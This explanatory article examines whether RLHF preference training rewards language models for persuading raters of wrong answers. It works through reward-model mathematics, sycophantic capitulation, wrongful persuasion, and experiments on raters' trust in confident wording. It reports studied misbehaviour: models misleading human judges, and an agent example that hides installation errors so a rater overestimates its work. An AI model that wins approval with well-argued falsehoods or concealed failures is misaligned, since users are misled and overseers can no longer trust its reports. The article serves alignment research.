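# Does preference training reward winning disagreements with raters over being correct?

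## How preference training works, and the ways to win a rater's approval

Preference training adjusts a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, to produce answers people prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers turned to it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended request, but almost anyone can compare two answers and pick the better one. For a poem or a birthday message, preference is almost the only thing to measure. But people also ask these models factual questions, and the answer they prefer may not be the true one. Someone may prefer an answer because it is correct, because it sounds correct, or because it matches what they already believed.

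Preference training could, in theory, reward a model for persuading people of wrong answers. This is easy to confuse with a better documented failure, in which the model abandons a right answer as soon as someone objects. The same training process can produce both.

### From sampled answers to a trained model

Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, turned such a model into an assistant called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. Then came the comparisons. For each of some 33,000 prompts the contractors saw between four and nine sampled answers and ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields up to six preference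 pairs, and a ranking of nine up to 36. (A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with a label recording which one the rater preferred.)

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) points out that the preferred answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer in a comparison, including the preferred one, may be wrong.

Human raters cannot keep up with the number of answers a model produces during training, so the developers train a second model to stand in for them. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. To fit it, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In words: the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, and it climbs smoothly from 0 to 1 as that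 difference grows. In symbols, for a prompt x and answers y₁ and y₂ with scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂):

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

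Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) across the rated pairs. If 70% of raters choose answer A over answer B, the best-fitting scores put A ahead by about 0.85. This calculation doesn't include whether either answer is true, so truth affects the scores only to the extent that raters notice it and care about it.

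In the last step the language model itself changes. In this role it goes by the name of policy, meaning a distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Since the reward model is an imperfect stand-in, a policy that chased its scores without restraint could end up producing strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and maximise:

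average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the starting model's, and β sets how strongly training penalises that movement. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula for how this optimisation shifts any given behaviour. A cruder method, best-of-N, leaves the policy unchanged and instead samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

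The KL penalty discourages strange answers much more than wrong ones. A fluent but wrong answer that the starting model already gives fairly often incurs only a small penalty, so training can easily make it more common if the reward model scores it highly.

Few large developers now rely on preferences alone. Lambert describes RLHF as one component of a longer process, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several aims of the company's reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The choice of signals and the weight given to each affect how the model behaves. People still supply training data. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, includes information that users, human trainers and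 researchers "provide or generate", but doesn't specify how much of it consists of preference labels. It is very hard to attribute a finished product's behaviour to preference training alone, and the concern about persuasion is greatest for questions that no program can check.

### Three scores for one answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three scores that a single answer can receive, and base an experiment on them. Suppose a model is asked which planet is nearest to Earth, averaged over time. The correct answer is Mercury. Venus comes closer to Earth than any other planet does, but it also spends long stretches on the far side of the Sun, farther away than Mercury ever gets. The model produces two answers. One says Mercury and adds a dry sentence about averages. The other says Venus and explains, truthfully, that Venus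 has the neighbouring orbit and that no planet comes closer to us.

Developers would like to maximise a correctness score, which gives the Mercury answer 1 and the Venus answer 0 no matter who reads them. For harder questions, experts typically have to establish the correct answer without a time limit, which makes this score too expensive to use at scale.

Human approval means that a particular person, who usually has only a few minutes, accepts the answer. A reader who half remembers that Venus's orbit is next to Earth's may well accept the Venus answer, and its explanation will make that more likely.

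Training reward is the number that the optimisation uses. Suppose the reward model gives the Mercury answer 1.2 and the Venus answer 2.0 (invented figures). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores predict that about 69% of raters would choose Venus. The reward model may never have been trained on a question about planets. It extrapolates from labels on other prompts, where raters may have preferred confident answers with a neat explanation.

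Approval can differ from correctness because raters make mistakes, and the training reward can differ from approval because the reward model predicts raters' judgments imperfectly. Reward hacking, which means raising the training reward without improving what it was meant to measure, can exploit either gap. A policy that produces high-scoring gibberish has hacked the reward, but any human reader will reject the gibberish. Wen and colleagues stress that misleading people is both harder and more harmful, because the wrong answer has to convince the human as well as score well with the reward model.

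### Who does the rating, and what they can check

"Human feedback" covers people in quite different positions.

InstructGPT's contractors were annotators who judged answers to prompts that mostly came from other people. An annotator can compare several answers side by side, and contradictions between them show that at least one is wrong. With enough time, an annotator can also look things up, but cannot ask the model a follow-up question or be sure what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness when labelling the training data, and truthfulness above helpfulness in the final evaluations. A contractor labelling training data could therefore spot an error, follow the instructions and still rank the erroneous answer first.

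In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), the AI company Anthropic had raters take part in the conversations they judged. A crowdworker writes a message, sees two possible replies, picks the more helpful and honest one, and continues from there. A conversation typically yields about four comparisons. Raters know what they meant to ask, and they can probe a doubtful answer or argue with it. The researchers told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and they noticed that workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work, even though one click would have revealed the problem.

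End users are the third source of labels. They give a lot of feedback in total but little per conversation. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model for Meta's chatbot on heart reactions, which users leave on roughly one reply in a thousand, often to end a conversation warmly. There is no second reply to compare with, so the reward model estimates the probability that a single reply will receive a heart. Developers can also look for feedback in what users write next. *WildReward* (2026), a method for doing this, started from a sample of 10,000 exchanges, in which about 82% of the follow-up messages carried no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% positive. Some of the complaints were unjustified, for instance when a user objected to a proper refusal. Unlike hired raters, users find out whether the advice worked, such as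 whether the code runs. But a heart given on the spot comes before they find out, and people often ask a question because they can't judge the answer.

These positions also differ in whether a rater can lose an argument. An annotator who reads a transcript of a disagreement between a user and a model is not part of the argument. The model's reward depends on the annotator's opinion of the exchange, so the user's giving in helps the model only if it impresses the annotator. A crowdworker who disputes an answer and then chooses between two replies is both arguing and judging. Lambert lists it as an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers, given the risk of sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering someone at the expense of accuracy). Splitting the roles makes it hard to continue the conversation in real time,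 because somebody else has to decide which reply comes next.

### Who is right, and who gives way

Suppose the rater and the model disagree about a factual question, one of them is right, and one of them eventually concedes. There are four possible outcomes.

| | The rater gives way | The model gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is right** | Justified persuasion | Capitulation |
| **The rater is right** | A wrong answer successfully defended | Correction |

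In the planets example, the model capitulates if it says Mercury, the rater replies that it is surely Venus, and the model apologises and agrees. In justified persuasion, the model instead explains the average distances and the rater accepts Mercury. If the model had started with Venus and the rater objected, switching to Mercury would be a correction. The model would successfully defend a wrong answer if it used Venus's closest approach to persuade the rater, who was right, to abandon Mercury.

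(Real disputes are messier. Both sides may be wrong, or neither may budge.)

All four outcomes end in agreement, so all four can win the rater's approval. The final answer is correct in only two of them, justified persuasion and correction. A training signal based only on whether the rater was satisfied does not distinguish these two from the others.

The table also leaves out a case that is probably very common, in which the rater has no view of the matter, finds the Venus answer plausible and accepts it. The model then wins approval for a wrong answer without any disagreement. Wrongful persuasion is any case in which a rater comes to accept a wrong answer from the model, so it includes both this case and the successful defence.

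Capitulation and wrongful persuasion both leave a person holding a false belief. In capitulation the model agrees with the rater's error, while in wrongful persuasion it convinces the rater of its own. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as endorsing a false stance that the user's own message conveys, which includes capitulation but excludes cases where the rater had no stance to begin with. Training a model to keep its position regardless of who is right should reduce capitulation, but it could easily lead the model to persuade more raters of wrong answers.

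### What it would mean to reward winning over being correct

The claim has a weaker and a stronger form, neither of which requires the model to intend anything. In the weaker form, training reward rises with persuasiveness even among wrong answers, so a model that cannot find the right answer still gains by making its wrong one more convincing. In the stronger form, a persuasive wrong answer earns more reward than a correct answer the model could have given instead, so in a dispute, defending the wrong answer earns more than admitting the mistake. Only the stronger form fully fits the phrase "winning over being correct", though the weaker one would be enough to make a model's errors harder to catch.

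Random mistakes by raters are not enough for the stronger form to hold either. If raters flip a coin on the questions they don't understand, the right answer's lead in the Bradley-Terry scores shrinks towards zero but does not turn negative. For the stronger form to hold, the raters' choices or the way the reward model generalises from them must systematically favour the persuasive wrong answer.

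Evidence that preference training rewards winning disagreements over being correct could appear in the labels, the reward model or the trained policy. In the labels, raters would choose persuasive wrong answers when correct ones were available. The reward model would score those wrong answers higher than the correct ones. In the trained policy, Wen and colleagues propose checking whether approval rises out of proportion to correctness and whether the raters' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accept as correct, also rises.

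To illustrate that last test with invented numbers, suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Judges accept 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, for an approval rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%. After preference training, the model still gets 50 right, but judges now accept 40 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Approval rises to 70% and the false positive rate to 60%. That second rate might have risen only because the trained model fails on different questions, ones where judges would have made mistakes anyway. Wen and colleagues therefore compute it only on questions that the model gets wrong both before and after training.

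A flat or falling false positive rate after training would count against both forms, provided the judges worked under conditions like those of real raters. It would count against the stronger form in particular if reward models scored plain correct answers above well-argued wrong ones, and admitting an error above skilfully defending it. Higher approval alone wouldn't settle the question, because a model that has become more accurate should win more approval too. Frequent capitulation wouldn't settle it either, because it suggests that training rewards agreeing with people rather than winning arguments with them.

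## What theory predicts when a model and a rater disagree

When a rater disputes an answer, the model can concede or hold its ground. Which response becomes more common during training depends on how the reward model scores each and how often the starting model gave each. Shapira and colleagues worked out the exact relationship for conceding. The same mathematics applies to persuasion, though they didn't use it for that.

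### How training reweights a model's answers

The training objective trades reward against drift from the starting model. If training finds the best possible trade-off, the resulting policy has a simple form:

new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(βr(x, y)) / Z

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Here β is the reciprocal of the penalty weight in the earlier formula, so a larger β means stronger optimisation. The penalty weight of 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used corresponds to a β of 50.

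Take a dispute in which the rater is wrong. The starting model concedes 40% of the time, and the reward model gives every concession 1.5 and every firm reply 1.0. (All the numbers are invented.) At β = 1 the weights are about 4.48 and 2.72, so the new chance of conceding is

0.4 × 4.48 / (0.4 × 4.48 + 0.6 × 2.72) ≈ 52%

At β = 2 it is about 64%. At β = 50 it would be practically 100%, though real training only approximates this optimum.

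The general rule takes one more step. Let g be 1 for answers that show some behaviour and 0 for the rest, and write w for the weight exp(βr). Averaging over the starting model's answers, the behaviour's old frequency is E[g] and its new frequency is E[gw] / E[w]. The difference is

change in frequency = (E[gw] − E[g]E[w]) / E[w] = Cov(g, w) / E[w]

So a behaviour becomes more common exactly when the answers showing it have a larger average weight than the others. The derivation holds for any behaviour.

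When β is small, w is close to 1 + βr. For a behaviour that starts with frequency p, the rule then reduces to

change ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the behaviour − average reward without it)

Shapira and colleagues call the last factor the mean reward gap, and under weak optimisation its sign determines whether the behaviour grows or shrinks. In the example, the formula gives an increase of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 12 percentage points, at β = 1 and 24 at β = 2, both very close to the exact values. The factor p(1 − p) also matters, because training has very little to amplify if the model already answers consistently whatever the user believes. If the starting model had conceded only 1% of the time, the same gap would have raised that to 2.7% at β = 2.

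Under strong optimisation, the gap in average scores can wrongly predict which kind of reply becomes more common, because exponential weights favour rare answers with very high scores. Suppose concessions always score 1, while firm replies score 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Concessions have the higher average, and at β = 0.1 their share rises from 40% to 41%. At β = 1 it falls to about 10%, because the few firm replies that score 5 now get most of the weight.

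Best-of-N follows a similar rule that uses ranks instead of scores. If U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, then picking the best of N changes a behaviour's frequency by N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)). The formula is exact when there are no ties. In the original example, every concession outscores every firm reply, so the selected reply is a concession unless all N samples are firm. Concessions therefore make up 64% of selected replies at N = 2 and 87% at N = 4. A reward gap of 0.01 would have produced the same percentages, because the selection depends only on how the answers rank.

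### How raters' choices create the gap

Optimisation amplifies a reward gap but doesn't create one. Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to raters' comparisons between a reply that agrees with the user's false belief and one that corrects it. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, the mean reward gap equals the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing reply, averaged over such pairs. The gap of 0.5 in the example corresponds to raters preferring the agreeing reply only about 62% of the time.

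Training can make agreement rarer even when raters prefer it in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative because the tenth reply's large negative value outweighs the small positive values of the other nine. Weak optimisation therefore makes agreement rarer.

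The result is also less certain when raters' preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, for instance because they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the raters' log-odds favour agreement but the fitted reward model favours correction. They prove that this reversal cannot happen if the raters' bias towards agreement is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on such pairs.

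One possible reason raters lean towards agreement is that agreeable replies feel kinder. Another is that the rater shares the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions have the worst effect when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, but they haven't tested this. Separate labellers would probably help less against wrongful persuasion than against shared misconceptions, because a new annotator who knows no more about planets than the first is just as open to a persuasive argument for Venus.

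Shapira and colleagues tested whether the gap predicts the direction of change. They took questions to which a user had attached a doubt or a wrong answer, generated agreeing and correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then ran best-of-N on a different language model. As predicted, sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the rest. But they used the same reward model to measure the gap and pick the winners, so the test mostly shows that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's, and gives little evidence about where the gap came from. The agreeing and correcting replies were also generated with different instructions, so some of the gap may reflect tone.

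*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a stronger test of the covariance account by studying how a hidden trait passes from a judge model to the model it scores. The researchers scored every answer with two judges and split the reward into the part the judges shared and the part on which they differed. The differing part made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance. When they trained on the shared part alone, the model still learned the format of the task, but the trait no longer spread. The judges were language models, so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not show that human raters supply a harmful covariance.

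### From giving in to persuading

The rule applies to wrongful persuasion if g marks answers that are wrong but convincing. Suppose the starting model gives three kinds of answer to the earlier question of which planet is nearest to Earth on average. The percentages follow from the reweighting formula.

| Answer | Reward | Starting model | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury (correct) | 1.2 | 20% | 32% | 64% |
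| Venus, argued well | 1.0 | 30% | 39% | 35% |
| Venus, argued badly | 0.2 | 50% | 29% | 1% |

The correct answer has the highest score here, so the stronger form of the claim, that a persuasive wrong answer scores higher than a correct one, is false by construction. The well-argued wrong answer still becomes more common at first, because it displaces the badly argued one. With stronger optimisation, the correct answer becomes dominant and the model is right far more often. By then, about 97% of its remaining errors are well argued, up from 38%, which makes them much harder to catch.

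If the well-argued Venus answer scored above Mercury instead, more optimisation would eventually drive accuracy on this question towards zero. The average score for all persuasive wrong answers could hide such a case. Raters may spot the error in most of them and mark them down, while a few that nearly everyone accepts earn very high scores. Weak optimisation would then make persuasive wrong answers rarer, but strong optimisation could bring back the few that raters accept.

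So far each answer has had a fixed score. In an actual dispute, the payoff for defending a mistake may depend on whether the defence works. Suppose the model has given a wrong answer and the rater, who is right, objects. Admitting the error earns r_concede. Defending it earns r_persuaded if the rater comes round and r_unpersuaded if not. With a chance q of success, defending pays more on average when

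q × r_persuaded + (1 − q) × r_unpersuaded > r_concede

As long as a persuaded rater gives a higher score than an unpersuaded one, this rearranges to

q > (r_concede − r_unpersuaded) / (r_persuaded − r_unpersuaded)

Suppose conceding an error earns a reward of 0.7, a failed defence 0.2 and a successful one 0.9. Defending then earns more on average than conceding if it succeeds more than 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%, of the time. A model that persuaded raters 80% of the time would average 0.76 by defending its errors, against 0.7 for admitting them. With this small incentive, a model that starts out defending half its mistakes would defend about 51% of them at β = 1 and 65% at β = 10.

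The threshold depends quite a lot on how raters score a model that fails to convince them. If they leniently give it 0.5, a 50% chance of convincing them is enough.

If raters score the model no higher when it persuades them than when it concedes, the threshold is 100% or more, and no amount of skill makes defending an error score higher than conceding. So the incentive depends on whether people reward a model more for changing their minds than for admitting that they were right. Either seems possible. People enjoy being right, but a concession also tells them that the model's first answer was wrong, whereas a persuaded rater thinks that the model was right all along and that they have learned something.

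The formula has no term for who is right, so the same calculation applies when the model defends a correct answer. If true answers are easier to defend, a model might pass the 71% threshold mostly when it is right, and training would then favour standing firm in those cases. This depends on raters being able to tell a good argument from a bad one, which is hardest on the questions where they most need the model's help.

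The calculation also assumes that the reward comes after the rater has reacted, which is true of a rating given at the end of a conversation. A reward model that scores each reply on its own has no information about whether the rater changed their mind, so it can reward persuasion only by favouring replies that look persuasive.

### When the rater sees only part of what happened

Raters can also misjudge a model because they cannot see everything it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a rater who sees only some of an AI agent's work, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever run seems better under that belief. If developers train on these preferences as though the rater had seen everything, the policy maximises how good its work looks to the rater.

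Lang and colleagues split the rater's mistakes in two. Overestimation is the amount by which a run looks better than it is, and underestimation is the amount by which it looks worse. Averaged over a policy's runs,

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

If the policy that looks best and the policy that is best really differ, the first has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so the left-hand side is larger for it. The right-hand side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. In the first case, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation (the term doesn't imply intent), the policy looks better and the rater overestimates it more. In the second case, overjustification, the policy gives the rater a less pessimistic picture but does worse work as a result.

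Both examples involve an agent installing software while the rater reads a log. In the first, the agent has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips, and can use a command that suppresses error messages. An empty log could mean that the agent never tried, or that it tried, failed and hid the failure. If the rater thinks the second explanation is unlikely, the agent earns more reward by hiding errors, a form of deceptive inflation, than by letting them show.

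In the second example, the agent installs NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, and a successful installation leaves no message by default. A rater who suspects that silence means the agent skipped the installation will reward a long, detailed log that nobody wanted to read, a problem called overjustification. Scepticism is therefore not a simple cure for trusting raters' tendency to reward hidden failures, because suspicious raters reward unnecessary proof instead.

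In simulations with an artificial rater, the agent switched strategies exactly where the theory predicted in the first example, and its behavior matched the theory in all but four settings in the second. Lang and colleagues also tried correcting for the rater's limited view in four test cases where ordinary training failed to find the best policy. A version of training given an exact description of the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three of them. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback didn't contain enough information to identify the right policy. The correction is a proof of concept, since nobody has an exact description of a real rater's beliefs.

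The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, a single rater with fixed goals, and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry pattern. It also assumes that what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, and that the rater doesn't know how the policy tends to behave. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how often the policy hides errors would discount empty logs correctly, and the gap between apparent and true value would average zero.

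A more important omission for disputes is that the agent in this model never tells the rater anything. The rater sees only traces of events. Lang and colleagues mention an AI that manages someone's money and falsely assures them that the money is growing, but they leave such cases out. The theorem therefore doesn't cover persuasion by talking.

The bookkeeping still carries over to single answers, however the rater came to be wrong. If right answers count as 1, wrong answers as 0, and the rater either accepts or rejects, then

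approval rate = share correct + share wrong but accepted − share right but rejected

In the earlier illustration with 100 questions, the model answered 50 correctly, and raters accepted 20 wrong answers and rejected 10 correct ones, so approval was 60%. After training, raters accepted 30 wrong answers and the other two numbers stayed the same, so approval rose to 70%. When approval rises and accuracy doesn't, raters must be accepting more wrong answers, rejecting fewer correct ones, or both. Theory alone can't determine which. A model that only learned to explain its correct answers better would also gain approval, because raters would reject fewer of them.

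### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy for capitulation. Among all the policies that agree with a user's false belief no more often than the starting model does, they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary training would have produced. It turns out to be the policy that training would produce with a corrected reward:

corrected reward = r − λA

A is 1 if the reply agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. The penalty λ has a closed form:

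λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the starting model's average of exp(βr) over agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average over the other replies. In the example with scores of 1.5 and 1.0, λ is 0.5 for any β. The penalty cancels the gap, so conceding stays at 40%. Training no longer increases capitulation, but it doesn't reduce what was already there. A separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single shared penalty, which holds agreement down only on average.

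The penalty applies only to prompts in which the user's belief is false, so developers have to know during training which beliefs are false. If they know that, they could often reward the correct answer directly. The argument for using the penalty instead is that it changes the rest of what preference training teaches as little as possible. The penalty also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a strongly optimised policy may find ways to agree that the detector misses. Nor does it prevent a model from convincing a user who had no view to begin with.

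Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, which they say "remains theoretical", but they point to an earlier experiment with a similar correction. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a small classifier on a reward model's internal activations to produce a sycophancy score, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. They then had a language model comment on 300 poems, with the user claiming to like or dislike each one, and selected the highest-reward comment from up to 32. Selecting from more comments made the chosen comment depend more on the user's opinion under the ordinary reward, but less under the corrected one. Because comments on a poem have no correct answer, the experiment did not test how the correction affects responses to users who are right about a fact.

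That omission matters because a penalty for conceding that applies whether the model's belief is true or false also discourages the model from admitting errors. In the persuasion example, a blanket penalty of 0.2 lowers the reward for conceding from 0.7 to 0.5. The chance of persuading the rater above which defending an error earns more reward on average than conceding then drops from 71% to 43%. With a penalty of 0.5, that threshold falls to zero, so defending the error earns more on average whenever the model has any chance of persuading the rater.

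Experiments with other methods suggest that stubbornness is a side effect. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on preference pairs that favoured keeping a correct answer when a user objected without evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also became about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown evidence. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a similar result for models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users. When these models had got a question wrong and a user tentatively suggested the right answer, they accepted it only 27–47% of the time.

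One explanation is that deferring to users and updating on reliable sources draw on the same ability. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that interventions that made a model defer less to users also made it less responsive to sources it had reason to trust, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the two drops. Models told that only a private grader would see the answer deferred about as much as they otherwise did. This second result is consistent with the reweighting theory, which requires only that deferential answers scored well in training, not that the model seeks approval.

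The trade-off isn't inevitable, though. On a dataset of questions about obscure people and things, Ma and colleagues' training both reduced capitulation and improved responsiveness to evidence. When they added examples of accepting good evidence, the same Llama model improved on both measures on three of four datasets, while Qwen3 did so on only one. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that training only for resistance destroyed models' ability to accept correct arguments, while training on examples of both resistance and acceptance gave the best overall accuracy.

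Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, built this balance into the reward. They gave models the same question with two opposing sets of evidence, while a supposed authority insisted on the same opinion both times. One part of the reward penalised agreement with that opinion, and other parts rewarded the model for giving the answer it would have given from the evidence alone. This lowered sycophancy in all five models they tried. The agreement penalty still applied when the evidence supported the authority, so the other parts had to outweigh it. Their method requires developers to control the evidence in the prompt, which they can rarely do in a live dispute with a rater.

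## Experiments on human judges

The theory describes what training does with raters' mistakes, but not how often raters make them. Researchers can measure that without training a model. They show people answers already known to be right or wrong, vary the wording or the arguments, and count how many wrong answers people accept.

### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do everyday things. A hidden instruction told the model either to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to sound cautious and unsure, while a baseline version left the tone alone. Two more versions asked for simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the 1,500 answers, and a separate group rated their overall quality from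 1 to 5. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request.

| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers' estimate | Researchers' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which actually had the most. Their estimate was a bit more than half the researchers' figure for cautious answers, and less than a tenth of it for assertive ones. Complex language had no such effect.

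The researchers' column is the less reliable one. If the 300 answers were spread evenly over the five versions, each percentage is based on about 60 answers, and the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two or three of them. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they concede that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased. The instructions also affected length as well as tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

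The cautious answers got the lowest quality ratings, and the assertive ones were rated slightly higher than the baseline. Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68 across all the answers, though good answers may sound more confident because they are good. In a companion experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. A factual error lowered it much less, even though another group of crowdworkers had spotted the error.

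People also seem to judge truth partly by their overall impression of an answer. When crowdworkers were shown an answer to a different request, they correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though its statements were just as true.

The error checkers were instructed to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers, so time spent searching lowered their hourly pay. Median pay came to more than £13 an hour, which means they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair.

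These results support part of the weaker claim, that a model can gain approval by making its errors more convincing. The experiment didn't test whether people would choose a confident wrong answer over a plain correct one. Hosking and colleagues noticed that Llama 2, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. They call this preliminary, since the models also differed in other ways. Command, a Cohere model that had also learned from preference scores, sounded less assertive at the same quality, so preference training doesn't necessarily make a model sound more assertive.

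### Stated certainty, length and explanations

A model can also express confidence by stating how certain it is of its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 208 people made decisions with an AI system's help and rated their own confidence from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged about 5.9 when the system reported high certainty and 5.6 when it reported low certainty. The correctness of the advice also affected their confidence, but only about a quarter as much. Adding an explanation did not change their confidence. Relying on reported certainty is sensible if the system is right more often when it reports high certainty, so this is a weakness only if training can raise reported certainty without raising accuracy.

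The evidence on length is weaker. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. This is a correlation, and annotators may have preferred the longer answers because they were more useful.

Explanations seem to make people accept more answers, right or wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) randomly assigned 25 people to each of several conditions and gave them a stake in judging correctly. People accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was lowest when the explanation included arguments both for and against the answer.

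"False trust" here means the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so unlike the false positive rate, it also depends on how often the model is right. In the earlier illustration, judges at first accepted 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so false trust would be 20 out of 60, or 33%, while the false positive rate was 40%. With 25 people per condition, the ranking of the explanations is more informative than the exact rates.

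*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) comes closer to a dispute. Participants made a choice, saw an AI suggestion and could then switch. When their choice was right and the AI's suggestion was wrong, people with no experience of AI switched 40.2% of the time and experienced users 32.3%. When their choice was wrong and the AI's suggestion was right, the figures were 51.0% and 47.1%. So people followed good advice more often than bad, but only by 11 to 15 percentage points. Experience mostly made them less willing to switch. In one subgroup, the explanations hardly helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones. People in that group switched to wrong suggestions 73.3% of the time and to right ones 76.7% of the time.

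Citations have a similar effect. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people compared two answers, then saw the same answers with an explanation added. Showing sources raised trust more than the other kinds of explanation, but only for factual or technical questions. This fits Anthropic's observation that its crowdworkers liked replies with links they hadn't clicked. But the study measured trust, and a reader may be right to trust a properly sourced answer.

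### One adviser or two

In most of these experiments, people hear from a single source. Researchers who study how to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for the supervisor often compare consultancy with debate. In consultancy, the researchers assign one model an answer to argue for, which is wrong half the time, and a judge decides whether to accept it. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and can attack each other's arguments.

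Persuasiveness affects the two arrangements differently. Let a be the chance that the judge accepts a right answer from a single adviser, and f the false positive rate. With two possible answers, and an adviser that is wrong half the time,

adviser's success rate = (a + f) / 2

judge's accuracy = (a + 1 − f) / 2

In an invented example where a is 90% and f is 40%, the adviser succeeds 65% of the time and the judge is right 75% of the time. If a more persuasive adviser raises a to 95% and f to 60%, its success rate rises to 77.5% but the judge's accuracy falls to 67.5%. An adviser that always won would reduce the judge's accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing at random.

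Only one side can win a debate, and the judge's accuracy is how often the side with the right answer wins. Making both debaters more persuasive therefore improves accuracy if it helps that side more than the other.

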